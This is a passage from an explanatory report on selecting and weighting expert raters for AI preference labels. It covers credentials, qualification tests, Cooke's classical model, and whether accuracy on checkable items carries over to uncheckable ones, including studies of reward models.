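Even on tasks that suit experts, some experts are more accurate than others, and a developer has to decide which applicants to hire. It can judge them by their credentials, meaning their degrees, years of experience and reputation. It can also use a qualification test, a set of known-answer items that applicants must pass to work as raters.

### Reputation and accuracy in six workshops

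In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman, McBride and colleagues tested whether highly regarded experts give more accurate answers. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 experts from fields such as medicine, epidemiology, veterinary science and ecology. Participants described their training and experience to one another, then privately scored everyone, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on how well each person would answer questions about the workshop's topic. A person's status was the average score from their peers.

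The participants largely agreed about status. People's scores for themselves correlated with their peers' scores for them at 0.68 to 0.94, and the correlation was high even in workshops where most people were strangers and had heard only a one-minute introduction. Status correlated most consistently with years of experience (0.49 to 0.84) and less consistently with publications and qualifications.

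The experts then estimated five to ten facts, such as quantities and probabilities from unpublished results or regulatory databases. They answered in private, saw the group's estimates, in most cases discussed them, and answered again. The table gives the correlation between status and error, so a negative figure means people with higher status were more accurate.

| Workshop | People | Questions | Before discussion | After discussion |
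|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal and plant biosecurity, Melbourne | 21 | 10 | −0.39 | 0.12 |
| Animal and plant biosecurity, Christchurch | 24 | 10 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| Frog ecology | 13 | 8 | 0.19 | −0.47 |
| Public health | 25 | 5 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Risk analysis | 20 | 6 | −0.31 | −0.44 |
| Weed ecology | 14 | 8 | −0.37 | −0.33 |

None of these correlations is statistically significant, and Burgman and colleagues conclude that status is a poor guide to accuracy. But the groups were small. With 20 people, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.44 to be significant, so a single workshop would usually miss a moderate link. Five of the six later correlations are negative, though one is practically zero. The average weighted by workshop size is about −0.19 before discussion and −0.18 after, with a plausible range of roughly −0.37 to 0.01 each time. High status therefore probably improves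 accuracy slightly.

The true correlation may also be stronger, because a score based on five or ten questions depends a lot on luck. If only 40% of the variation in people's scores reflected lasting differences in accuracy, a measured correlation of −0.18 would correspond to a true one of nearly −0.3. Even then, many highly regarded experts would be less accurate than their junior colleagues.

Burgman and colleagues say that every group contained at least one person who was consistently accurate, and that only testing could identify them. The first claim is weakened by the fact that in a group of 20, somebody will probably do well on a handful of questions by chance. Their advice to combine people's answers has better support. Discussion improved average accuracy in every workshop, and the group's average answer after discussion was generally at least as accurate as that of its most highly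 regarded member.

The workshops compared people within a field, from relative beginners to specialists with decades of experience, so they didn't test whether a degree helps tell a biologist from a physicist. GPQA's 31-point gap between experts and non-experts suggests that a degree is very useful for that.

### How Cooke's classical model turns test scores into weights

Test scores can be used to decide how much each expert's opinion should count, as well as whom to admit or reject. Roger Cooke of Delft University of Technology developed the "classical model" for this purpose in the late 1980s. Public bodies have used it to assess risks from volcanoes, melting ice sheets and food poisoning.

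The analyst first asks the experts seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn but the experts don't know. One such question was how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for salmonella in the United States in 2016. Each expert answers with three numbers: one that they think the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals. Over many questions, if the expert is well calibrated, 5% of the true answers should fall in the lowest interval, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest.

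The calibration score measures how far the expert's results depart from that pattern. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, give the formula. Let M be the number of seed questions and s₁ to s₄ the shares of true answers that fall in the four intervals. Then:

mismatch = 2M × [s₁ ln(s₁/0.05) + s₂ ln(s₂/0.45) + s₃ ln(s₃/0.45) + s₄ ln(s₄/0.05)]

The score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show at least this much mismatch by chance. With ten questions, an expert whose four intervals contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true answers scores 0.83, the highest possible. An expert with counts of 3, 2, 2 and 3 scores about 0.002, because six of the ten answers fell outside the two middle intervals, which should have held nine.

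Small differences in this score mean little. In an example from Hanea and Nane, two experts give identical answers except that one expert's middle values are exactly right on four questions. The formula counts those four answers in the lower middle interval, so the expert with the better guesses scores 0.39 instead of 0.83.

An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the model also includes an information score, which is higher for more concentrated estimates. For a percentage that could lie anywhere from 0 to 100, the answers 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, while 40, 50 and 60 score 1.14. The analyst averages this score over the questions and multiplies the average by the calibration score. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cutoff get no weight.

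Suppose three experts have these scores, and the cutoff is 0.05:

| | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 51% |
| Expert B | 0.39 | 1.14 | 0.44 | 49% |
| Expert C | 0.002 | 2.00 | 0.004 | 0% |

Expert C is the most precise of the three but gets no weight, because that precision was unjustified. The analyst combines the other two by taking a weighted average of their probabilities. If A gives a 40% chance that a cost will stay under a million dollars and B gives 80%, the combined estimate is about 60%.

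Poorly calibrated experts are common, even among those with credentials. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, analysed 49 studies with 530 experts, all of whom had passed some form of credential check before joining a panel. About three quarters of them had calibration scores below 0.05.

### Do the weights work on new questions?

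Weights naturally look good on the questions used to set them. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of 33 studies when the same seed questions were used to set and test the weights. Critics have asked whether the advantage holds on other questions.

Clemen (2008) raised that doubt in *Comment on Cooke's classical method* and also asked whether the scoring gives experts a reason to report their beliefs honestly. He left out one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would still do better in at least 9 of 14 studies about 21% of the time.

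Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, checked half of Clemen's numbers and confirmed them, but argued that the method was biased. Leaving out a question raises the weight of the experts who answered it badly, just before the test asks the panel to predict that very answer. Cooke instead split the seed questions of 13 studies in half and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons. If neither method were better and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least 20 wins would be about 0.5%. (Cooke's figure of 0.12% is the chance of at least 21.)

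Lin and Cheng applied Clemen's approach to more studies. They found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they extended the analysis to 40. Colson and Cooke object that some of Lin and Cheng's values differ greatly from the published ones, and that Lin and Cheng didn't report checking their program against the standard software.

Newer tests set the weights using 80% of the seed questions and score the combined estimate on the other 20%. Performance weights did better in 26 of 33 studies in Colson and Cooke's analysis and in 42 of 49 in the larger one by Cooke and colleagues. Either result is very unlikely to be due to chance.

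The measure of success is more open to dispute. Both analyses score performance by multiplying calibration by information, the same product that sets the weights, and Cooke took part in both. On calibration alone, equal weights did better in the 49 studies, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43. Performance weights won on the combined score because they gave narrower ranges. Narrower ranges are valuable for planning flood defences, but this advantage doesn't apply to preference labels, which have no ranges.

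Giving a best guess is closer to what a rater does. For best guesses, the simple average of the experts' middle values had a typical error 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted estimates. Combining the experts' full probability distributions with equal weights reduced this ratio to about 1.13. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts how uncertain they were, and only a little from weighting them by test score. The comparison also appears to use the same questions that set the weights, which would make the weighting look more accurate than it is.

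Cooke and colleagues have stronger evidence that experts really differ. They shuffled the answers to each question among a panel's members, 1,000 times per study. If the differences between experts were luck, about 2 or 3 of the 49 real panels should have had an average calibration score above the 95th percentile of their shuffled versions, but 20 did. They estimate that luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies.

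Identifying the best experts is harder than showing that they exist. One study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. When Cooke and colleagues calculated the experts' weights from every possible set of 13 questions, eight experts received some weight at least once. Seven of them received anywhere from none of the weight to all of it, depending on which three questions were left out. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seed questions, but only 12 of the 49 studies that Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) list in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* had that many.

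A developer could weight preference labels in a similar way. If raters make independent mistakes, the best weight for a rater with accuracy a is ln(a / (1 − a)), the same quantity as the reward gap in the earlier section on scoring. A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 65% of the time gets 0.62, so the better rater should outvote three of the less accurate raters but not four. The weights depend on accurate estimates of each rater's accuracy, which a short test doesn't provide.

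### What a 20-item test can tell

Suppose a qualification test has 20 pairs of answers and a pass mark of 16. A strong rater, whose true accuracy is 80%, would fail about 37% of the time, and a weak rater, whose true accuracy is 65%, would pass about 12% of the time.

The accuracy of the applicants who pass also depends on who applies. In the table below, a quarter of the applicants are strong (80% accurate) and the rest are weak (65%).

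| Pass mark | Strong raters who pass | Weak raters who pass | Share of those passing who are strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 91% | 42% | 42% |
| 16 of 20 | 63% | 12% | 64% |
| 18 of 20 | 21% | 1% | 85% |
| 73 of 100 | 97% | 6% | 85% |

A pass mark of 18 selects as good a group as the 100-item test, but it rejects four fifths of the strong raters. This may be acceptable if applicants are plentiful, but it is a serious loss if the developer needs paediatric cardiologists and only thirty have applied. The same arithmetic applies to other thresholds, including InstructGPT's soft cutoff of 75% agreement.

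Test scores also overstate how well successful applicants will do at work. With the pass mark at 16, those who pass score 84% on average, but their true average accuracy is about 75%. This is regression to the mean. The pass mark selects people who were skilled, lucky or both, and their luck on the test doesn't carry over to the job. If accuracy falls by 9 or 10 points after hiring, most of that fall would be expected even if every rater were working as hard as before. To measure the new raters' accuracy, a developer has to test them on fresh known-answer items and ignore their qualification scores.

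Retakes weaken the test further. If a weak rater may try three different versions, the chance of passing at least one rises from 12% to 31%. Mistakes in the answer key lower both raters' pass rates. If the key names the wrong answer in 10% of pairs, the strong rater's pass rate falls from 63% to about 38%, and the weak rater's from 12% to 7%.

### Leaked items and selective care

Qualification tests are expensive to write, so developers have a reason to reuse them, and people who have taken a test can share the answers. Seeing the answers to 5 of the 20 items raises a weak rater's chance of passing to 35%. Seeing 10 raises it to 75%, which is higher than an honest strong rater's chance.

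New items are the best protection. The developer can also mix old and new items and compare the scores. A rater who gets 95% of the old items right and 65% of the new ones has probably seen the answers. But the developer could still end up paying expert rates to someone who pastes every question into a chatbot. The comparison doesn't catch this, because the chatbot may do equally well on old and new items.

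A rater can also be honest and capable during the test but careless afterwards. Suppose someone is right 85% of the time when working carefully and 60% when rushing. If they know which items are tests, they can take care on those and rush the rest. The developer will then record 85% accuracy for labels that are right 60% of the time.

Hiding known-answer items in ordinary work helps only if raters can't recognise them. An item may stand out because it is unusually clear-cut, covers a familiar exam topic or has appeared before. Hanea and Nane describe a similar problem with seed questions, since experts may spot the ones about past facts. They suggest that questions about future events blend in better because nobody knows the answers yet.

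A more reliable approach is to choose the test items after the work is finished. The developer picks 50 completed labels at random and pays someone independent to check each one by running the code or tracing the original measurement. The rater can't prepare for this, because any label might be among the 50. An accuracy estimate from 50 labels has a margin of error of up to about 14 percentage points, which is small enough to tell 85% accuracy from 60%. The method doesn't work for pairs that nobody can check.

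### Estimating skill without an answer key

When several people label the same pairs, their agreement can reveal who is more accurate even if nobody knows the right answers. Suppose each pair has one correct answer and the raters make mistakes independently. Two raters with accuracies a₁ and a₂ agree when both are right or both are wrong, which leads to:

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

Three raters produce three such equations, enough to solve for all three accuracies. Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of pairs, raters 1 and 3 on 66%, and raters 2 and 3 on 62%. The left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2a₁ − 1)² = 0.64. Assuming all three raters do better than chance, rater 1 is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for rater 2 and 70% for rater 3.

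This method fails when labelers share misconceptions. The three generalists in the first section agreed on all ten pairs and were each right on seven, but the equations would estimate their accuracy at 100%. If a specialist joined them and labeled the other three pairs correctly, those labels would look like mistakes.

Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, estimate skill while training a language model on the labels. They treat each label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess:

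P(label) = β × P(label according to the model) + (1 − β) / K

K is the number of possible labels, and β is the annotator's skill. Training adjusts the model and every annotator's β together. Accurate annotators tend to give labels that fit a consistent pattern, so their β rises and their labels have more influence. This works even when each item has only one label and agreement between annotators can't be measured.

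In question-answering tests with simulated annotators, Ghiasvand and colleagues' method beat ordinary training in 152 of 162 comparisons. They also used labels from real crowdworkers on four text-classification tasks. When each comment had one label for whether it was a personal attack, a mid-sized model reached 92.4% accuracy with their method, compared with 84.7% with ordinary training.

The annotators in those real crowds varied unusually widely in quality, because the researchers kept only those who agreed most and least with the known answers. On the fourth task, where trained raters of similar quality had labelled emotions, the method made almost no difference. A developer that has already screened its experts may have a pool more like this group of trained raters.

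The skill estimates were also weakest when there were only two possible labels, as with preference labels. In one simulation, an annotator who was right 90% of the time received a β of 0.28, which by the formula corresponds to only 64% accuracy if the model's predictions are correct. The simulation was harsh because the other two annotators were wrong 90% of the time. The estimates still ranked the annotators correctly, and Ghiasvand and colleagues advise using them to decide whom to trust more, not as measures of accuracy. Their models were also far smaller than the ones developers train today.

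### What credentials add

A developer can check a doctor's licence in a public register within minutes, while specialists need many hours to write a hundred sound test questions in cardiology. A licence also requires years of supervised work and exams far longer than any test a developer is likely to set.

Credentials also give some evidence of rare knowledge. A topic that comes up in 1% of pairs has only an 18% chance of appearing in a 20-item test, so the test won't check whether a rater knows most of the unusual diseases or obscure statutes they may meet. A specialist qualification shows that its holder has studied the field systematically, though it doesn't prove that they know any particular disease or statute.

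Experience can also be informative, especially early in a career. The fingerprint trainees in the previous section matched qualified examiners only after years of practice, so requiring a few years' experience would have excluded the newest trainees without any test. Burgman and colleagues' results suggest that further seniority is much less informative.

Credentials also make labelers easier to hold accountable. A named, licensed professional has a reputation to lose, and a developer can ask them to explain a label or stop them from applying again under another name. This may discourage careless labeling, although a medical board is unlikely to discipline a doctor for it.

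A developer can combine the two methods, and checking credentials before giving the test can select a much better group of raters. Suppose a quarter of all applicants are strong raters, but 60% of those with a relevant qualification are. Among people who score at least 16 out of 20 on the same test, 64% of all applicants and 89% of qualified applicants are strong raters.

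## Does accuracy on checkable items carry over to uncheckable ones?

A developer may test raters on 100 pairs with known answers and then use their labels for thousands of pairs without known answers. The developer is assuming that accuracy on checkable items predicts accuracy on uncheckable ones. Transfer is the degree to which it does. Cooke's performance weights also depend on transfer.

Accuracy can carry over to an uncheckable pair only if that pair has a correct label. The correct label may be one that nobody can discover, such as which of two treatment plans would have helped a patient more. If the two answers differ only in taste or values, neither label is correct, so accuracy is undefined for that pair.

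Suppose raters' accuracy on uncheckable pairs averages 70%, with a standard deviation of 6 points, and a developer hires someone who is two standard deviations above average on checkable pairs. If c is the correlation between the two kinds of accuracy:

expected accuracy on uncheckable pairs = 70% + c × 2 × 6 points

A correlation of 0.8 gives 79.6%. With a correlation of 0.2, the developer has hired an outstanding test-taker and gained only 2.4 points.

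### What has to hold

A score on checkable items is a fair estimate of accuracy on uncheckable ones if:

- both kinds of item call for the same skill
- both kinds are about equally hard
- raters take as much care when nobody can check their work

An expert's advantage over a non-expert changes with the difficulty of the pairs, even if both raters' skill stays the same. Suppose an expert is right on 80% of checkable pairs and a non-expert on 65%. In the Bradley–Terry formula, these accuracies correspond to score gaps of 1.39 and 0.62. If the answers in uncheckable pairs are only half as far apart in quality, the gaps halve, the raters are right 67% and 58% of the time, and the expert's advantage shrinks from 15 points to 9. Accuracy on ordinary answers may also not carry over to answers that training has optimised to win raters' approval. Gehrmann cites evidence that such training can make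 errors harder for people to detect.

The best argument for transfer is that knowledge and care help with both kinds of item. A pharmacist who knows the maximum dose of a painkiller can use that knowledge in a quiz or when comparing two long treatment plans. A rater who skims will miss errors in both. In the earlier simulation with patient messages, physicians missed a misspelt drug name about as often as they missed clinical errors, which suggests that inattention limited their accuracy on very different items.

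The best argument against carry-over is that items with answer keys are an unusual sample, favouring recall and short, closed answers. A preference label for two treatment plans may depend on whether a plan is complete, how it accounts for a rare but serious risk, and whether its tone will frighten the patient. A doctor can recall drug interactions very well but have had almost no feedback on weighing risks. Kahneman and Klein argue that professionals are often skilled at one task in their field but not at another, which makes this a serious concern.

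Poor transfer can mean that a test understates the experts' advantage rather than overstating it. Non-experts can look up many checkable facts, so the experts' advantage might be larger on items that nobody can check.

### Does forecasting skill persist?

Forecasting is a good source of evidence because forecasts can eventually be checked. According to Longterm Wiki, a secondary summary of Tetlock's research, forecasters' accuracy in one year correlated at 0.65 with their accuracy in the next, and about 70% of superforecasters kept that status. By the same calculation as above, someone two standard deviations above average one year would be expected to be 1.3 above average the next. However, these figures show persistence only between questions of the same kind.

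There is also some evidence that the skill carries over to new subjects. For example, superforecasters tied with experts in the 2022 tournament. The review *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* found only one study that compared a crowd of skilled forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters did about 3% better. But the review also suggests that expertise may matter more in complex fields such as machine learning, which is consistent with the superforecasters' weaker forecasts of AI progress.

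Rethink Priorities regards the link between short-term and long-term forecasting skill as an open question. The most direct evidence comes from *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023), which scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 at 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster over time on topics where specialists had no advantage in shorter forecasts. This is mildly encouraging for transfer, because it suggests that useful knowledge keeps some of its value over longer periods.

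Tetlock and colleagues warn that the samples were small, the measures of expertise were inadequate, and the forecasters were rushed. The result also depended on a few events. The specialists' lead would have grown if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

Long forecasts also require a skill that short ones don't test. If an event has an independent chance f of happening each year, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is:

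1 − (1 − f)^T

If an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance that it happens at least once in 25 years is about 22%. Someone who judges each year correctly but reports the average will say 1%, and someone who adds the years together will say 25%. A test with one-year questions would give both people the same score as someone who combines the years correctly.

The 2022 tournament can't yet show whether forecasters who were accurate on short-term questions are also better at long-term ones, because nobody knows the long-term outcomes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the next set of questions resolves in 2030 and will let researchers directly compare short-term and medium-term accuracy.

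### Do accurate reward models produce better models?

Reward models provide a different test. Researchers can measure a reward model's accuracy on pairs with a correct answer, use its scores to train a language model, and ask people whether they like the language model's responses.

Frick and colleagues tested nine reward models in a project called Preference Proxy Evaluations. A small language model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model scored the answers, and its scores determined which of two answers counted as preferred in training. This produced nine versions of the language model that differed only in the reward model used to train them. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous answers, then cast 12,190 votes on these versions and three unaltered models.

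In the published scores, a reward model's average accuracy on correct-or-incorrect pairs has a correlation of about 0.60 with the popularity of the model it helped train. With only nine reward models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.9. Leaving out the most accurate reward model lowers the correlation to about 0.33.

The correlation also depended on the subject of the test. It was about 0.75 for mathematics pairs but only about 0.15 for pairs made from GPQA questions. One likely reason is that all nine reward models scored between 53% and 59% on the GPQA pairs, so their accuracy varied too little to predict much. A qualification test that is too hard for every applicant would have the same problem.

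Accuracy at predicting other Arena users' preferences was a better guide to popularity than accuracy at identifying correct answers, and Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 for their evaluations. This is to be expected, because the outcome was also Arena users' preferences. When they adjusted the final votes for style, the correlations for preference pairs fell slightly and those for correct answers didn't change, so part of the preference test's advantage may have come from a shared taste in style.

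They also found that a reward model's lowest scores across prompt types predicted popularity better than its average score did. They suggest that training exploits whatever weakness a reward model has. If the same is true of human labels, a tester should look at each rater's worst subject as well as their overall score.

Some systems are good at one kind of judgment and weak at the other. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) lists scores for nine public models on both kinds of pair from Frick and colleagues' collection:

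| Average score | Human preferences | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Five general language models | 65% | 59% |
| Four dedicated reward models | 59% | 60% |

Across all nine models, the correlation between accuracy on correct answers and accuracy in predicting people's preferences is about −0.1. A developer who chose among them by the first score would have learned almost nothing about the second.

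The link is much stronger when the outcome depends mostly on correctness. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested 113 reward models by having each choose the best of 16 answers to each question from seven standard benchmarks. The reward models' accuracy on a separate set of items correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose. Their accuracy at spotting factual errors was the best predictor of that quality.

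The same accuracy predicted the results of reinforcement learning poorly. In a trial with 17 reward models, very low scores somewhat predicted bad results, but models that scored between about 50% and 68% did similarly well. Some high-scoring reward models also failed to improve a language model from a different family. The benefit of accuracy therefore depended on how the developer used the scores, which the developer could not learn by testing the reward model alone.

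### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A rater may also choose the correct answer for a reason that won't work on other items. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models that explain their choices in words. Their accuracy differed by less than a percentage point on each of three benchmarks, but the same language model improved when trained with one and got much worse when trained with the other.

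The two reward models differed more in their explanations than in their labels. On one benchmark, the harmful reward model explained 59% of its correct choices with a reason that missed the real difference between the answers, such as praising one answer's bullet points when the other answer was insensitive. The helpful reward model did this for 40% of its correct choices. Across the reward models tested, the results of training had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with accuracy, but 0.92 to 0.96 with the share of items where both the label and the reason were right.

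These figures call for caution because the comparison appears to cover only seven reward models, and one language model both wrote most of the reference explanations and graded the others against them. The low correlations for accuracy also depend on the one reward model that failed. Without it, the published scores give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81. Accuracy therefore predicted results fairly well among similar reward models but did not identify the one that caused serious damage.

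Lai and colleagues also found that training a reward model only for correct labels could make its reasons worse. One model's accuracy rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of its correct choices with a bad explanation rose from 40% to 47%. A qualification test that scores only labels might likewise favour people who have learned to recognise test items. Asking raters for a one-sentence reason and marking it would help to catch them.

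### Does noticing an error change the label?

Frick and colleagues built their correct-or-incorrect pairs on the assumption that expert humans would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one. But the earlier results on annotators' overall scores and on Godlee's reviewers show that people's overall verdicts do not always reflect the errors they notice. Neither study measured each rater's factual accuracy and then tested whether more accurate raters gave better overall labels.

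Suppose an expert identifies the flawed answer in 90% of pairs, but prefers it anyway in 15% of those cases because it is more complete. A non-expert identifies the flawed answer in 70% of pairs and prefers it anyway in only 5% of those. Both choose at random when they miss the flaw. The expert prefers the sound answer 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 81.5% of the time, and the non-expert does so 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 81.5% of the time. Their labels are equally accurate, even though the expert is 20 points better at finding errors. The expert may have been right to discount some errors as trivial, but no one can tell from the labels alone.

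### How to test transfer directly

One design uses items that look like matters of judgment but have a correct answer hidden from the raters. For example, two replies to a patient who reports fatigue might recommend different next steps. The tester knows from the patient's later records which reply would have led to the right diagnosis. The raters see only the original complaint and the two replies, and have no reason to think their answers can be checked. The tester then compares the raters' accuracy on these pairs with their accuracy on ordinary exam-style pairs.

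The tester can also tell a random half of the raters that someone will check a particular item. If 85% of the labels are right with the warning and 78% without it, about 7 points of accuracy depend on raters expecting a check.

A hidden-key test needs many items per rater, because luck in short tests makes a real correlation look weaker. Suppose half the variation in scores on each test reflects lasting differences between raters and the rest is luck. A true correlation of 0.8 will then look like 0.4. The test also needs many raters. With 30 raters and a measured correlation of 0.5, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.17 to 0.73.

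Another design is to store labels until a new way of checking them appears. Raters might compare two long mathematical proofs that no program can yet verify. If a program can verify them two years later, the tester can score the old labels. Unlike in forecasting, the correct answer already exists when the rater chooses. This takes little extra work, since the developer only has to keep the labels and their dates.

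Both designs share a weakness, because items with a definite test result or a provable answer may be simpler than items that can never be checked. A strong correlation would show that accuracy on obvious test items carries over to realistic ones, but extending that result to uncheckable items would still be an inference.

### Splitting a medical judgment

Testers can avoid part of that last step by dividing a judgment into questions of fact, which they can score, and questions of value, which they can't. Suppose a 70-year-old woman who takes the blood thinner apixaban asks a chatbot about new back pain. Reply A bluntly suggests paracetamol and mentions no warning signs. Reply B is warm and thorough. It tells her to seek urgent care if she has numbness around the groin or trouble controlling her bladder, but it recommends ibuprofen, which raises the risk of bleeding in people on blood thinners.

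| Question for the rater | Correct answer | Can the tester score it? |
|---|---|---|
| Does either reply suggest a drug that is risky with apixaban? | Yes, reply B | Yes |
| Does either reply leave out signs that need urgent care? | Yes, reply A | Yes |
| Which fault would harm more patients like her? | Unknown | Only with data on many patients |
| Which reply has the better tone? | None | No |
| Which reply is better overall? | Depends on the answers above and their weights | No |

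If physicians answer both scorable questions correctly for 80% of such pairs, and laypeople for 40%, the physicians clearly know more when they make the overall choice. But the scores don't show that physicians weigh the risk of bleeding against the risk of a missed emergency more wisely, or that the patient would agree with how they weigh them.

The tester can also measure how much the missing facts affected the raters' choices. After the raters choose a reply, the tester tells them both facts and lets them choose again. If physicians change 8% of their labels and laypeople change 30%, the physicians' original labels were closer to the ones they would give when fully informed. The tester takes each rater's values as given, so this comparison doesn't require an answer key for the overall choice.

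The tester should collect the overall label first, because asking about drug interactions prompts raters to look for them. Some raters will stick to their first choice to appear consistent. To avoid this, the tester can give a random half of each group the facts before they choose, then compare the two halves' labels.

### Rewarding honest answers without a key

Some methods try to find the best answer, or the best raters, without any ground truth. Dražen Prelec and colleagues proposed the "surprisingly popular" vote for cases where the majority is wrong. Each person chooses an answer and predicts how many others will choose it. The method selects the answer that gets more votes than predicted.

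Suppose 65 of 100 raters prefer answer A, which repeats a common misconception, and 35 prefer the correct answer, B. Those who chose A expect 85% of people to agree with them. Those who chose B know the misconception is common, so they expect 75% to choose A. The average prediction for A is 0.65 × 85% + 0.35 × 75% = 81.5%. Only 65% chose it, so A is less popular than expected and B wins.

The method works only if the people who know the truth also know that others don't. If the 35 raters who chose B had expected only 25% to choose A, the average prediction would have been 64%, and A would have won. The method also fails when every expert shares the misconception, and it needs far more raters than the two or three who usually label a pair. On questions of taste, a surprisingly popular answer is only one that more people chose than raters predicted.

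Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues developed reciprocal scoring for questions without a timely answer. It rewards people for predicting the judgment of another skilled group. For example, two panels might separately estimate the chance that one treatment plan is better than another. The tester scores each person by how close their estimate is to the other panel's median. If everyone expects the other panel to reason carefully from the same evidence, the best strategy is to reason carefully too.

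The method discourages specialists from reporting knowledge that the others lack, which is the knowledge a developer is paying for. Suppose a specialist believes the chance is 80% but expects the other panel to say 55%. If the specialist has predicted the panel correctly, the squared penalty is (0.80 − 0.55)² = 0.0625 for an honest answer and zero for an answer of 55%.

Weiss and Shanteau proposed measuring expertise by the ratio of discrimination to inconsistency. A rater scores several answers, then scores them again later. Discrimination is the variance of the answers' average scores, multiplied by the number of times the rater scored each answer. Inconsistency is the variance among repeated scores for the same answer, averaged over all answers.

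| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Discrimination | Inconsistency | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater X | 8, 9 | 6, 5 | 3, 4 | 2, 3 | 14 | 0.5 | 28 |
| Rater Y | 6, 8 | 4, 6 | 5, 3 | 3, 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Random scores would typically give a ratio of about 1, so rater Y is only a little more consistent than chance. Rater X clearly distinguishes between the answers, but perhaps on the wrong basis. A rater who scored answers by word count would be perfectly consistent, with an infinite ratio. Raters may also remember their earlier scores, which raises the ratio without making them better judges.

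The ratio is most useful for ruling people out, and so are repeated preference labels. A rater's changes of mind set a lower limit on their error rate, as disagreement between two raters does, but someone who never changes their choice could still be wrong every time.
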